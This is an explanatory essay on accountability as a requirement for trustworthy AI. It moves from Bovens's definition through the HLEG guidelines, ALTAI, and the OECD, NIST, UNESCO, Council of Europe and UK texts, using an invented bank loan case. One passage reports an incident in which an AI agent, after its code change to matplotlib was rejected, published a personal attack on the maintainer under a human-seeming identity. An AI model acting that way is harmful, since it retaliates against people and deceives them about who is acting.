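# Accountability as a requirement for trustworthy AI: from ethical principles to concrete obligations

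## What it means to be accountable for an AI system

Accountability is among the values that governments, companies and professional bodies name most often in their guidelines for building and using artificial intelligence (AI). It means that some person or organisation should have to answer for the result when a computer system ranks job applicants, flags a tax return or scores a borrower. Anyone who has to put this principle into practice needs to know who must answer, to whom, for what, and what happens if the answer is inadequate.

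The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, traces it to 1085, when William I of England required property holders to render a count of what they possessed. It now usually means the reverse, that those in authority answer to the people under them. The term has also become vague. Bovens complained that it "resembles a dustbin filled with good intentions", and *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) points to substantial evidence that the disciplines using it still share no definition. Bovens, who was writing about the European Union, proposed a deliberately narrow definition. Much work on AI starts from it, including *Follow the Norm* (2026), a study of the rationales that AI models produce.

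### The accountable party and the forum

Bovens defines accountability as a relation between an accountable party and a forum. The accountable party has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the accountable party may face consequences. Either can be a person or an organisation, and a forum might be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist. The literature usually calls the accountable party the "actor" or the "agent", but "agent" can be confusing in writing on AI, where an "AI agent" is a program that carries out tasks with little supervision.

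Under this definition, a press release does not amount to accountability because, although it may explain conduct, it addresses no particular forum. A company that answers questions voluntarily also falls outside the definition, because it has no obligation to answer. So does public consultation before a decision, which gives people influence without requiring anyone to justify anything.

Scholars disagree about the last part, consequences. Bovens sided with those who include the possibility of a sanction in the definition, because it separates being held to account from volunteering information. The forum need not punish anyone. Bovens also preferred the word "consequences" to "sanctions", since an ombudsman can often secure redress without any power to fine, and forums sometimes reward good conduct. Kun (2025) is blunter in *Can AI be Accountable?*: "If there is no sanction, then there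 is no accountability." Kun's historical example is clause 61 of Magna Carta, which in 1215 let any four of twenty-five elected barons bring a complaint to the king and demand redress, backed by armed force. Kun also records the political scientist Staffan Lindberg's narrower view that accountability includes only sanctions for failing to answer or answering inadequately. The disagreement matters in practice because a rule can punish a bank that ignores a customer's question without punishing one that answers fully but turns out to have discriminated, or the reverse.

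An invented loan case helps keep the parts distinct. A software firm develops a credit-scoring system and trains it on the repayment records of past borrowers. A bank buys the system and sets the minimum score for a loan. The bank then refuses a loan to a customer who scores below that minimum.

According to *Accountability in artificial intelligence* (Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, 2023), accountability requires three conditions. The first is recognised authority. Accountability normally follows delegation, in which one party hands over tasks or powers, the other accepts that it will have to answer for their use, and both accept the standards and procedures as legitimate. The second is interrogation, meaning outside scrutiny, since a party that answers only to itself is not accountable. The third is limitation of power: the forum can monitor and evaluate what the accountable party does, which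 constrains arbitrary use of the power. In the bank example, recognised authority is missing if the bank replies to the refused customer purely as a courtesy. Interrogation is missing if the bank sends a form letter that nobody will discuss. The customer sees no limit on the bank's power if no objection, however good, could change how the bank uses the score.

Delegation fits the loan case imperfectly. The bank delegated work to the software firm, but the customer delegated nothing to either of them. Novelli and colleagues treat the delegating party and the forum as the same for simplicity, but note that they can differ. In *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, Lechterman (2021) borrows terms from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron to distinguish agent accountability, which someone owes to the party that gave them the job, from forensic accountability, which concerns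 wrongdoing and its victims under general moral or legal standards. In Lechterman's example, the World Bank is highly accountable to the governments that authorise it but strikingly unaccountable to the people its decisions affect. Its defenders and critics each have a point, but they overlook this difference and argue about separate kinds of accountability. The software firm could similarly answer all the bank's questions without answering any from the person whose loan depended on the score.

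### Seven features, filled in twice

Novelli and colleagues break the accountability relation down into seven features, each paired with a question. In their loan example, a bank using AI is accountable to a customer for its creditworthiness algorithm on the ground of discriminatory data. The bank is held to account through a request for explanation that may lead to a revision. If a software firm is also involved, the features must be specified separately for each accountability relation.

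| Feature | The bank answers to the customer | The software firm answers to the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Context (what for?) | Consumer lending | Supplying software for consumer lending |
| Range (about what?) | The refusal, including the choice to rely on the score and where to set the line | How the firm chose its data, trained the system and tested it |
| Accountable party (who?) | The bank | The software firm |
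| Forum (to whom?) | The refused customer | The bank |
| Standard (according to what?) | Lending and discrimination law, the bank's own lending policy | The purchase contract and the accuracy it promises |
| Process (how?) | A request for reasons, then a complaint | Test reports and contract reviews |
| Implications (what follows?) | A fresh decision, a correction, compensation | Repairs, a withheld payment, the end of the contract |

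Context comes first because nobody can identify the other six without it. Most of the argument tends to be about the range. A credit score leads to a refusal only once a bank sets a threshold for it, so an account that covers only the software leaves out the bank's part in the decision. Novelli and colleagues make the same point more generally when they call for a "sociotechnical" approach, which considers the software together with the people, rules and habits around it.

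The bank's customer can demand reasons for a decision but cannot compel a fresh one. In Bovens's account, the body that asks the questions need not be the one that imposes the consequences. Ombudsmen and audit offices, for example, usually cannot enforce their findings and depend on the backing of a parliament or minister. The customer would similarly need the backing of an ombudsman, a regulator or a court.

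### What accountability is for, before and after the event

Novelli and colleagues group lawmakers' aims in setting up accountability into four goals. Compliance means holding the accountable party to legal, ethical or technical standards, so the firm checks that its scoring system meets them before selling it. Report means recording conduct well enough to explain it later, so the bank keeps each score with the data behind it. Oversight means examining those records, as when a financial supervisor pulls a sample of refusals. Enforcement means imposing consequences on the bank, such as a fine or an order to reconsider.

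A regime that lacks one of the four can still be a kind of accountability, though Novelli and colleagues call it a surrogate. Voters, for example, hold governments to account with scarce and unreliable information, and international bodies often have reports but no enforcement. Because AI technology is new, lawmakers lean towards agreeing common standards first, which means compliance. Accountability then tends to appear as a general quality that systems ought to have rather than a concrete legal mechanism.

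The goals of accountability also differ in timing. Proactive accountability specifies in advance what an accountable system should look like, with clear roles, lines of command and checks before release. Reactive accountability begins after something has happened and deals with explanation, judgement and repair. Novelli and colleagues found that the proactive kind was dominant in both the 2019 ethics guidelines of the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI (HLEG) and the EU's AI Act, which was then still a proposal.

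This conflicts somewhat with the definition they start from. For Bovens, accountability is retrospective, and setting rules in advance is a form of control that may involve no account-giving. Advance rules and later account-giving are connected because people behave differently when they expect to be questioned. Kun goes further and treats better future conduct as the whole purpose of accountability, with punishment and reward as the tools. A fair way to reconcile these views is to count an advance check as part of accountability when some forum can later demand to see it and object. Under this approach, a checklist that the software firm fills in but nobody is entitled to read may be good practice, but it does not count as accountability.

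### Responsibility, liability and transparency

A variation on the loan case shows how accountability differs from three ideas often used in its place: moral responsibility, liability and transparency. Suppose an engineer at the software firm mislabels a column of training data, so that the system treats a recent change of address as a missed payment. The engineer was careless and bears some moral responsibility, but has no dealings with the customer and may never learn of the refusal. The bank is accountable to the customer because it made the decision, even though it tested the system as thoroughly as anyone could expect. Liability determines who pays. If the purchase contract disclaims the firm's liability, the bank may have to compensate the customer and recover nothing from the firm. Transparency alone would not make the bank accountable, since it could publish the system's entire documentation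 on its website without giving the customer any right to a reply.

Philosophers disagree about whether accountability can be separated from responsibility. Lechterman sets out a prominent view that nobody can be accountable for something without being responsible for it. Writers on computing have mostly rejected this view. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, held that being responsible for a harm is enough to make someone accountable for it, but that people can also be accountable without being responsible, as when a subordinate, a pet or a machine caused the harm. Novelli and colleagues add strict liability and collective action as cases of accountability without moral responsibility, and note that a person can also be to blame without owing an account to anyone in particular. For organisations that buy AI systems from others, only the view that separates the two is workable,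 because the bank could otherwise avoid answering any questions by showing that someone else made the mistake.

Liability is the obligation to compensate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* observes that people frequently confuse it with responsibility, and that focusing on who must legally pay leaves out much else of value. The customer can receive a settlement and still not know why the bank refused. Transparency is closer to a precondition for accountability. Bovens regards open information as something a forum needs, but publishing information does not by itself mean that any forum will scrutinize it.

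Andreas Matthias first argued that learning systems create a "responsibility gap", in which nobody can answer for a harm. *AUDITA* (2026) recounts how later writers split this into four gaps: culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. These distinctions affect what a remedy can achieve. Better records, for example, may narrow the gap in public accountability by helping a regulator establish what happened, but still leave nobody who deserves blame.

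### Many hands and many eyes

A forum that wants to hold someone to account may be unable to find the right person. Political scientists call this the problem of many hands. Bovens describes how public policies pass through many officials, some of whom leave before their ideas take effect. As a result, he argues, an organisation's conduct comes from "the interplay between fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". In the loan case, the people involved include whoever collected the repayment records, the engineers who chose and trained the model, the bank's purchasing team, the manager who set the line, and the employee who sent the letter.

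Bovens lists four strategies that a forum can use:

- Corporate: hold the organisation itself to account and leave it to sort out its own staff.
- Hierarchical: call the person at the top, who answers for everyone below and can question them in turn.
- Collective: hold any member answerable for the whole, which is quick and usually unjust.
- Individual: judge each person by their own contribution, which is the fairest method and the one that requires the forum to untangle who did what.

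The corporate strategy is clearly the best for the refused customer, because it does not require knowing how the bank works internally. It works less well between companies, because the bank and the firm can each blame the other.

The opposite problem is that of many eyes, where an organisation may have to answer to several forums that want different information and judge by different criteria. The bank could have to answer to the customer, a financial supervisor, a data protection authority, the courts and its shareholders. Their demands can conflict. A body that enforces equality law may want the bank to record applicants' ethnicity so that it can test for discrimination, while the data protection authority wants the bank to hold as little of that information as possible.

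When many people contribute to an AI system ("many hands") and many bodies oversee it ("many eyes"), bad management leads to what Novelli and colleagues call accountability gaps, where nobody answers for the system, and accountability surpluses, where excessive procedures create inefficiency. Bovens, who calls these deficits and excesses, warns that overly rigorous control can turn public agencies into rule-obsessed bureaucracies. Gaps and surpluses can exist together, as when a bank reports to five bodies but the firm that built its model reports to none.

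### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In 1996, Nissenbaum gave an early account of why computing in particular erodes accountability. She named four barriers, which were many hands, "bugs", the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability. In a notorious case from the period, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, injured and killed patients. Ethics Unwrapped's teaching case *therac 25* uses the four barriers to analyse what happened. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, revisits the barriers to see what machine learning has changed.

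Machine learning has worsened the problem of many hands, the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many people contribute to an outcome. A machine-learning system passes through problem definition, data collection, model choice, training, selection and monitoring, often with different people at each stage. Developers also build on models that other companies have already trained, which involved many people too. Cooper and colleagues nonetheless think tracing a harm through this chain is a technical challenge that people can meet.

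"Bugs" and scapegoating now work together as excuses. In 1996 a company could dismiss an error as normal for software. The excuse is more plausible with machine learning, because a statistical model will always get some cases wrong. Cooper and colleagues imagine a tumour detector with 94 per cent accuracy. If a patient complains about a missed tumour, the developers can reply that the model is performing as promised. If the patient rejects that reply, the developers can call the error a bug. The lender could similarly argue that some creditworthy people will always score too low, so the refusal is nobody's fault. The excuse hides the fact that people chose the model and decided that this error rate was acceptable.

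Blaming the computer treats it as though it were the accountable party. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet in a shooting. However, Lechterman reports that the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders hold that an artificial agent can be accountable without being responsible, since its operators can sanction it by modifying or deleting it. Even so, the bank would have to justify its decision to delete the scoring system, and the customer would still need a person or an organisation to question.

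Ownership without liability refers to companies that claim strong property rights in software while disclaiming responsibility for what it does. Licence terms help companies do this, but trade secrecy helps more because it gives suppliers grounds to refuse independent audits. For such cases Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability, which makes the party best placed to prevent a harm pay for it without proof of fault. By their own distinction, this compensates the victim but does not necessarily make anyone answer for the harm.

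The 2022 analysis is conceptual and does not measure how often each barrier defeats a claim. It does offer one reason for optimism. Computer scientists came to expect developers to find and correct discriminatory outputs, when they could have dismissed such outputs as bugs or as an inherent property of statistics.

In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) draw on 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals to derive 20 conditions under which, they argue, accountability is unachievable regardless of effort. Their test case is an incident involving OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents. An agent submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library. After a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on the maintainer. The agent used a human-seeming identity, and for over a week nobody could identify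 the person running it. The maintainer estimated that about a quarter of the online comments they saw sided with the agent.

The incident is a real accountability gap, and a clearer one than any in the loan case, where both companies can be identified. But "unachievable" is too strong, because Nguyen and colleagues say the condition holds only while the arrangement of people, systems and institutions stays as it is. If a platform required an identified operator behind every agent account, the maintainer would have someone to question. Some of their evidence for the 20 conditions is also weak, because one researcher coded all the interviews and the OpenClaw assessment relies on three public sources.

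### An odd item on the list

Ethical guidelines usually list accountability as one item among several. The HLEG made it one of seven requirements, alongside others such as transparency and fairness. It differs from the other six because it is also the means of ensuring that developers meet them, which is why Novelli and colleagues call it a "meta-principle" in the HLEG texts. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has the same structure. It lists principles for handling personal data, then makes the organisation in charge responsible for complying with them and requires it to be able to demonstrate that it does.

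Accountability therefore has little content of its own. According to Lechterman, it mainly serves to verify compliance with other principles once people have settled them, and it cannot settle them itself. If nobody has decided what a fair credit score is, the forum has no standard for judging the bank's answers about fairness, even if the bank answers every question. Lechterman still sees some use for accountability in that situation, because a duty to give accounts can expose egregious wrongdoing and provide experience that helps people develop better standards. Accountability can also conflict with the principles it serves. Kun notes that disclosure to a forum may be at odds with privacy, safety or intellectual property.

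### From principle to evidence

The way from a guideline to something an inspector can check has four rungs: principle, requirement, obligation, evidence. A principle is a general statement of value. A requirement is a property or process that the system and its makers must have if they are to honour the principle. An obligation is a specific duty on a named kind of actor, and evidence is the material that shows whether the actor fulfilled it. For the loan case, with an invented deadline, the line runs:

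Under the principle of accountability, someone must answer for automated credit decisions. This principle leads to the requirement that the bank can explain any refusal based on a score. The corresponding obligation is that the bank must give a refused customer the main reasons in writing within 30 days of a request, and the financial supervisor can fine it if it does not. The dated request, the bank's reply and the stored record of the score provide evidence of whether the bank complied.

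Most of the difficulty lies in the step from the second rung to the third. A bank could sincerely accept a statement as exact-sounding as "The bank can explain any refusal" and still never explain anything to anyone. An obligation exists only when it specifies a duty-holder, a forum, a test and a consequence. In the example, these are the bank, the supervisor, written reasons within 30 days, and a fine. These four elements condense the seven features. The duty-holder is the accountable party, the test combines standard and process, and the consequence is what follows. Context and range go into the wording of the duty.

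Plausible requirements often leave out who owes a duty, to whom, or by what standard. "Applicants should receive meaningful explanations" has no duty-holder, so the bank and the software firm can each assume that the other is responsible. "The firm shall document its training data" identifies the duty-holder but not who should receive the documents. "The bank shall report unfair outcomes to the supervisor" identifies both parties but lets the bank decide what counts as unfair. Even a well-written requirement has to reach the people it is meant for. In the interviews that Nguyen and colleagues analysed, a recurring theme was that people who build or operate AI systems were unaware of the ethical guidelines and professional standards written for them. That theme did not appear in any of the academic papers they reviewed.

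## Choosing a set of principles and reading what it says about accountability

An organisation that wants to write obligations of this kind can choose among hundreds of published lists of principles for AI. Most of them include accountability, but the choice matters because different lists attach different duties to the word. The HLEG's guidelines show how much the meaning can shift, because the group rewrote what it had said about accountability after publishing a draft and taking public comments.

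### Five principles and ten requirements

Smuha (2019), who coordinated the HLEG for the European Commission, describes the drafting in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The group had 52 members from companies, universities, trade unions and other organisations. They had six months to write a first draft and three more to revise it, and they had to adopt the result by consensus.

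The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) started from fundamental rights in EU law and worked towards practice in stages. In its example, the right to human dignity supports the principle of autonomy, which in turn calls for informed consent. The group took its five principles from AI4People, an academic project that had sorted earlier proposals under the four principles of medical ethics: beneficence (do good), non-maleficence (do no harm), autonomy and justice. The project then added explicability, which requires both that people can understand a system and that someone is accountable for it.

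The HLEG derived ten requirements from these five principles: accountability, data governance, design for all, governance of AI autonomy, non-discrimination, respect for human autonomy, respect for privacy, robustness, safety and transparency. Accountability came first only because the group listed the requirements alphabetically, to stress that all ten mattered equally.

The HLEG linked accountability to several principles. It mentioned accountability under autonomy, where people must keep responsibility for protecting fundamental rights. It also mentioned it under justice, alongside effective redress, and under explicability, alongside the idea that people may request evidence of what a system was told to look for.

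The requirement dealt almost entirely with what should happen after something goes wrong. The group listed financial compensation, fault-finding and reconciliation without payment, and made the choice depend on the activity and on how autonomously the system acts. If a system misreads a medical claim and wrongly refuses to reimburse it, money may be enough. After discrimination, the group thought, an explanation and an apology might matter at least as much as money. The first accountability question in the draft questionnaire was "Who is accountable if things go wrong?" Auditability appeared elsewhere in the document, as a technical method.

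### How ten became seven

More than 500 people and organisations commented on the draft. The HLEG presented its final text on 8 April 2019, with the seven requirements that appear in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). Four mergers and one addition account for the change:

- Governance of AI autonomy and respect for human autonomy became human agency and oversight.
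- Robustness and safety became technical robustness and safety.
- Respect for privacy and data governance became privacy and data governance.
- Design for all and non-discrimination became diversity, non-discrimination and fairness.

The group still listed transparency and accountability separately, and it added societal and environmental well-being. It also dropped the alphabetical order and put accountability last.

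The group dropped beneficence, which reduced the five principles to four: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Smuha lists beneficence among the group's most controversial points and adds that members often did not divide according to the interests they represented. Some of the draft's material on beneficence, such as its concern for sustainability, fits under the new requirement on societal and environmental well-being.

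### From fairness to the four parts of accountability

In the final text, the HLEG linked accountability closely to fairness, which it divided into two sides. The substantive side concerns how benefits and burdens fall on different people and whether they suffer unfair bias. The procedural side is the ability to contest decisions made by a system or its human operators and to obtain effective redress.

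The group then worked out what a person needs to contest a decision. The person must know whom to object to, so the organisation accountable for the decision must be identifiable. They must also know what to object to, so the organisation must be able to explain how it reached the decision. These needs lead to the accountability requirement, under which organisations should set up mechanisms that ensure responsibility for AI systems and their results, before and after release.

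Because accountability serves fairness as well as explicability, an adequate response must do more than explain the decision. In the loan case, the bank must tell the customer that a short employment history lowered the score, and the customer must also be able to argue that the score is wrong and have the bank reconsider.

The final requirement has four parts:

- **Auditability:** internal and external auditors can assess the algorithms, data and design processes. The organisation does not always have to publish its business model or intellectual property, but systems that affect fundamental rights should be open to independent audit.
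- **Minimising and reporting negative impacts:** the organisation identifies, assesses and documents possible harms, and protects whistle-blowers, trade unions and others who raise legitimate concerns.
- **Trade-offs:** when requirements conflict, the organisation acknowledges the conflict, weighs the risks to ethical principles and records its reasons. Whoever makes the choice answers for it.
- **Redress:** people who suffer an unjust adverse impact have an accessible way to put it right.

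The draft had advised organisations to document conflicts between objectives, but said there was no set way to resolve them. According to Smuha, commenters asked for guidance during the consultation, and the group added a section on trade-offs in response. The firmest rule in the requirement is in this section. If an organisation can find no ethically acceptable trade-off, it should not go ahead with the system in that form. The rule specifies a consequence, which few ethical guidelines do, but leaves the organisation to judge its own trade-offs.

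Redress is the only part that directly benefits the affected person. The others help auditors, managers and people who report problems. The HLEG also dropped the draft's opening question about who is accountable, although its reasoning about fairness depends on the customer being able to identify who that is.

### What ALTAI did to redress

The final guidelines included a trial questionnaire. The High-Level Expert Group on AI tested it in the second half of 2019 through 50 interviews with selected companies, two public questionnaires and an online channel for suggestions. In July 2020 the group published the revised version as *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*.

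ALTAI has two headings under accountability, auditability and risk management, where the guidelines had four. Auditability has two main questions. Risk management has six, which cover outside guidance or audits, training, an ethics board, continuous monitoring, a process for outsiders to report problems, and redress. Trade-offs are now part of the monitoring question. Under the accompanying text, organisations should still give reasons for their trade-offs and document them, but the text omits the earlier rule against proceeding without an acceptable trade-off.

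The last topic is redress. The 2019 questionnaire asked whether the organisation had adequate mechanisms for redress after any harm, and whether it informed users and third parties about them. ALTAI has only one question on redress, which applies to systems that can adversely affect individuals and asks whether "redress by design mechanisms" have been put in place. The glossary defines redress by design as planning backup systems and alternative procedures from the design phase, so that the organisation can detect and correct wrong decisions "taken by a perfectly functioning system".

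One strength of this definition is that it accepts that a system can wrong someone without malfunctioning, which makes it harder for a lender to dismiss a bad refusal as normal statistical error. However, the bank could answer "yes" if its own staff reviewed a sample of refusals each month, even if the customer could not request a review and never learned that reviews took place. The question also omits the compensation and apology in the 2018 draft.

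Complaints have a similarly limited role in ALTAI, which asks whether affected people can report risks or biases and whether their reports lead the organisation to revise its risk management. The bank could therefore use the refused customer's complaint to improve its system without having to reply to the customer.

Some of this follows from ALTAI's purpose. The HLEG wrote it for self-assessment, let organisations choose the questions relevant to them, and gave no guarantee that a system assessed with it would meet the seven requirements. A development team can reasonably concentrate on risks that it can reduce before release. But the bank would be wrong to treat the completed questionnaire as an account of its conduct, because the questionnaire has no forum. ALTAI's definition of accountability also lacks one, since it requires people to take responsibility for their actions and be able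 to explain them but doesn't specify who is entitled to ask for an explanation.

### Other texts, other duties

Several well-known texts place the duty on organisations. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its AI principles in 2019. *Accountability (Principle 1.5)* makes "AI actors" accountable for the proper functioning of their systems and for respecting the other principles, according to their roles, the context and the state of the art. They must also keep data, processes and decisions traceable so that people can analyse a system's outputs and respond to inquiries. The principle does not specify who may inquire.

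The OECD last revised the text on 3 May 2024. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, records that traceability and risk management moved to accountability from the principle on robustness, security and safety. These two duties now make up much of the accountability principle. The OECD also expanded the passage on risk management to stress cooperation between the parties and to mention labour and intellectual property rights.

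The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took a managerial approach in its voluntary 2023 AI Risk Management Framework. NIST lists "accountable and transparent" as a characteristic of trustworthy AI and relates it to all the others, but treats "valid and reliable" as their base. In the framework's more detailed guidance, NIST tells organisations to document roles and lines of communication, and makes senior executives responsible for decisions about AI risk. These instructions are useful, but they mostly concern accountability within an organisation.

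Other texts place much of the duty on governments. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), adopted by its member states in November 2021, lists "responsibility and accountability" as the eighth of its ten principles. Under this principle, responsibility for decisions based on AI must always ultimately rest with the people and organisations involved, never with the system. UNESCO also asks governments to ensure that harms are investigated and redressed, and tells them not to give AI systems legal personality.

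The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 9, a single sentence, requires each state that joins to adopt or maintain measures ensuring accountability and responsibility for adverse impacts on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty binds the states that ratify it, but does not itself impose duties on a private bank. For private companies, governments may either apply the treaty's principles or take other appropriate measures. Separate articles cover remedies and oversight.

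*A Pro-Innovation Approach to AI Regulation*, the UK government's 2023 white paper, covers accountability in two principles. The first, "accountability and governance", is that there should be effective oversight and clear lines of accountability. The second, "contestability and redress", is that people should be able, where appropriate, to contest a harmful AI decision. The government asked existing regulators to apply both principles, but said this would not create new rights or routes to redress at that stage.

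The table compares the texts by the four elements that turn a requirement into an obligation.

| Text | Duty-holder | Forum | Test | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLEG guidelines, 2019 | Organisations that develop, deploy or use AI, with no division between them | Auditors, in part | None | Redress, and a rule against proceeding without an acceptable trade-off |
| HLEG, ALTAI | The organisation assessing itself | None required | Questions without a pass mark | None |
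| OECD, principle 1.5 | "AI actors", according to role | Unnamed inquirers | None beyond "state of the art" | None |
| UNESCO, Recommendation | AI actors and governments | Left to governments | None | Governments should provide for investigation and redress |
| NIST, framework | Executives and teams within the organisation | Management | Set by the organisation | None |
| Council of Europe, Article 9 | The state | None in this article | Left to the state | None in this article |
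| UK, two principles | For regulators to clarify | Existing regulators | Left to regulators | Existing legal routes only |

None of the texts has all four elements. In *EU and OECD Ethics Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence*, Gasparotti (2019) found no major difference between the HLEG's guidelines and the original OECD principles, though the EU text was clearer and more detailed. That describes their aims fairly but is less helpful to someone writing obligations, because the HLEG promised redress to people who suffer harm, while the OECD's accountability principle does not mention redress.

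Each text is still a sensible starting point for some organisations. The HLEG's guidelines suit an organisation working under EU law, since recital 27 of the AI Act refers back to them. They also describe accountability in the most detail, dividing it into four parts. The OECD's principles suit a supplier with customers in many countries. According to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, 47 jurisdictions endorse them, including the EU, although they are not legally binding, as *OECD Revises its AI principles in the Era of Generative AI Proliferation* notes. NIST's framework is the most practical for a company that has not yet decided which manager does what.

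UNESCO's text is most useful to a government with few existing rules. The Council of Europe's treaty is most useful to anyone who wants to hold a ratifying state to a legal commitment. The UK's division suits organisations that make decisions about individuals, because they cannot satisfy the principle on redress by improving their internal governance. It would therefore be a good first choice for the bank in the loan case. The bank could then use the HLEG's four parts to fill in the detail.

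### Why agreement on the word proves little

Researchers have counted how often guidelines mention accountability, in studies from a period when organisations were rapidly publishing new principles. The first large study was *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019). *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2020) and *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, 2020) followed. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa and colleagues, 2023) has the largest sample of the four.

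| Study | Documents | How the researchers coded accountability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 | Within "responsibility", together with liability and acting with integrity | 60 documents |
| Hagendorff | 22 | As a separate item | Among three items found in about 80 per cent |
| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 | As a theme covering ten narrower principles | 97 per cent |
| Corrêa and colleagues | 200 | Together with liability | 134 documents |

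The results range from about two-thirds of documents to nearly all of them, partly because the studies used different samples and partly because they defined their categories differently. Fjeld and colleagues' accountability theme was the broadest. It included impact assessments, audits, appeals, remedies, legal liability, environmental responsibility and calls for new regulation, so a document could count towards the 97 per cent without giving anyone a right to question a decision. Corrêa and colleagues placed auditability with transparency, while the HLEG made it the first part of accountability.

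Jobin and colleagues noticed this problem in the guidelines they reviewed, which rarely defined responsibility or accountability and named different parties as accountable, including developers, designers, institutions and whole industries. Some also differed on whether an AI system could be held accountable as a person can.

The documents also draw on one another. The HLEG took its principles from AI4People, which had summarised earlier lists. In June 2019 the leaders of the G20, a group of major economies, welcomed AI principles drawn from the OECD text. Counting both an original and a version derived from it means counting the same choice of words twice.

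Organisations can also agree on the word "accountability" without committing themselves to much. Suppose the software firm in the loan case endorses the OECD principles and the bank completes ALTAI. Both can truthfully say they are committed to accountability. The firm has promised to keep its data traceable and the bank has described its risk management, but neither has promised to answer the refused customer. The counting studies are good evidence that organisations expect their readers to want accountability, but finding out whether those organisations agree on a duty would require comparing the duty-holder, forum, test and consequence in each document.

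Hagendorff argued that accountability, privacy and fairness are popular in part because they are among the values that engineers can most easily turn into technical solutions. This may be true of the parts of accountability that involve logs and documentation, but no technical feature can oblige a bank to reconsider a loan.

### Can principles work at all?

Mittelstadt (2019) made the best-known case for doubt in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI*. Many AI guidelines had converged on principles resembling those of medical ethics, as the HLEG's draft had done openly. Mittelstadt argued that the principles work in medicine because of institutions that AI development lacks, and identified four differences:

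- Doctors share the aim of promoting the patient's health and owe the patient a duty of loyalty. AI developers work mainly for employers and clients, whose interests may conflict with those of affected people.
- Medicine has a long professional history that has given its members common norms. AI development draws people from many disciplines and has no comparable tradition.
- Medicine has tested methods for turning principles into practice, such as ethics committees and professional guidance. In AI these methods were new or missing.
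- Doctors can lose their licence or face a malpractice claim. AI developers face few equivalent penalties.

The lack of penalties matters most for accountability. An engineer who ignored every principle on the software firm's website would not lose a licence, because the job does not require one. Mittelstadt also warned that broad agreement on principles can hide serious political and moral disagreement. For example, two people can endorse fairness in lending but disagree about whether equal refusal rates are fair.

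The most constructive reply is *Actionable Principles for Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Stix, 2021). Stix accepts that few changes in government policy can be traced directly to a set of AI principles, but argues that the way a group develops its principles can make them more useful to policymakers. The paper proposes that a group start by surveying the existing landscape, involve people from different sectors and take their feedback, and supply mechanisms for putting the principles into practice, as the HLEG did with its lists of technical and non-technical methods.

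Stix's main evidence is that in 2020 the European Commission based its proposed legal obligations for high-risk systems on the HLEG's seven requirements. This is a clear example of ethical guidelines influencing law, and it counts against the view that such documents are only public relations.

However, it is one case, chosen because it had succeeded, and Stix was the HLEG's coordinator while writing the paper. Another plausible explanation for the group's influence is that the Commission, which proposes EU legislation, had appointed it and asked it for policy recommendations as well as ethics guidelines. Smuha recounts that in June 2019 the HLEG called for the EU to consider mandatory traceability, auditability and advance oversight for systems with a significant impact on people. The Commission's incoming president had also promised legislation within her first 100 days. A group that followed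 all three of Stix's proposals without a legislator waiting for its work might have achieved much less.

The influence was also uneven. The Commission's 2020 white paper proposed mandatory requirements for training data, record-keeping, information, robustness and human oversight, but no separate requirement called accountability. The HLEG's principles thus had their clearest effect where officials could turn them into properties of a product or its documentation.

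Stix and Mittelstadt disagree less than they seem to, because Mittelstadt's claim is about principles *alone*, and in Stix's example a legislature took them up. Mittelstadt also proposed remedies, including licences for developers of high-risk systems and more attention to the ethics of organisations as well as individuals. Legislators and companies can use principles to decide what to work on, but the institutions Mittelstadt found missing still have to be built.

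### The objection to "trustworthy AI"

A separate criticism concerns the HLEG's choice of trustworthiness as its overall goal. AlgorithmWatch, a German civil society organisation, and members of a Swiss research group published *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework* in response to the 2018 draft. The response's main author, Loi (2019), asked what "trustworthy" adds to "reliable" or "ethical". The draft also left unclear who was supposed to trust whom. A computer scientist's trust in a system they maintain differs from a customer's trust in the company using it, and retraining the system may give both reason to reconsider.

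Loi also pointed out that trusting someone usually means relying on them without checking. The HLEG wanted people to trust AI, but it also wanted transparency, traceability and audits, which matter most to people who want to check. This is a particular problem for accountability, which depends on a forum that asks questions.

The HLEG answered part of the criticism. According to Smuha, other commenters had objected that only people can deserve trust. The final guidelines therefore state that trustworthiness covers all the people, organisations and processes around a system as well as its technical components. This specifies what should be trustworthy, but it does not explain why people who trust a system would want to scrutinise it.

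It is better to separate trust from trustworthiness, as the philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued. Trust is an attitude that people can misplace, while trustworthiness is the quality of deserving trust, whether or not anyone gives it. Audits and explanations can help people decide what to trust. Loi came close to this position by observing that most people will never inspect an AI system, and that their trust is justified only if a more expert and sceptical minority can do so for them.

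The answer works only if organisations aim to deserve trust more than to win it. The HLEG had both aims in its draft and hoped that trust would encourage people to adopt AI. Loi counted 24 business representatives among the 52 members and only five from civil society. Smuha notes that consensus prevented any group from imposing its views on the rest. It also allowed any large group to resist wording it disliked.

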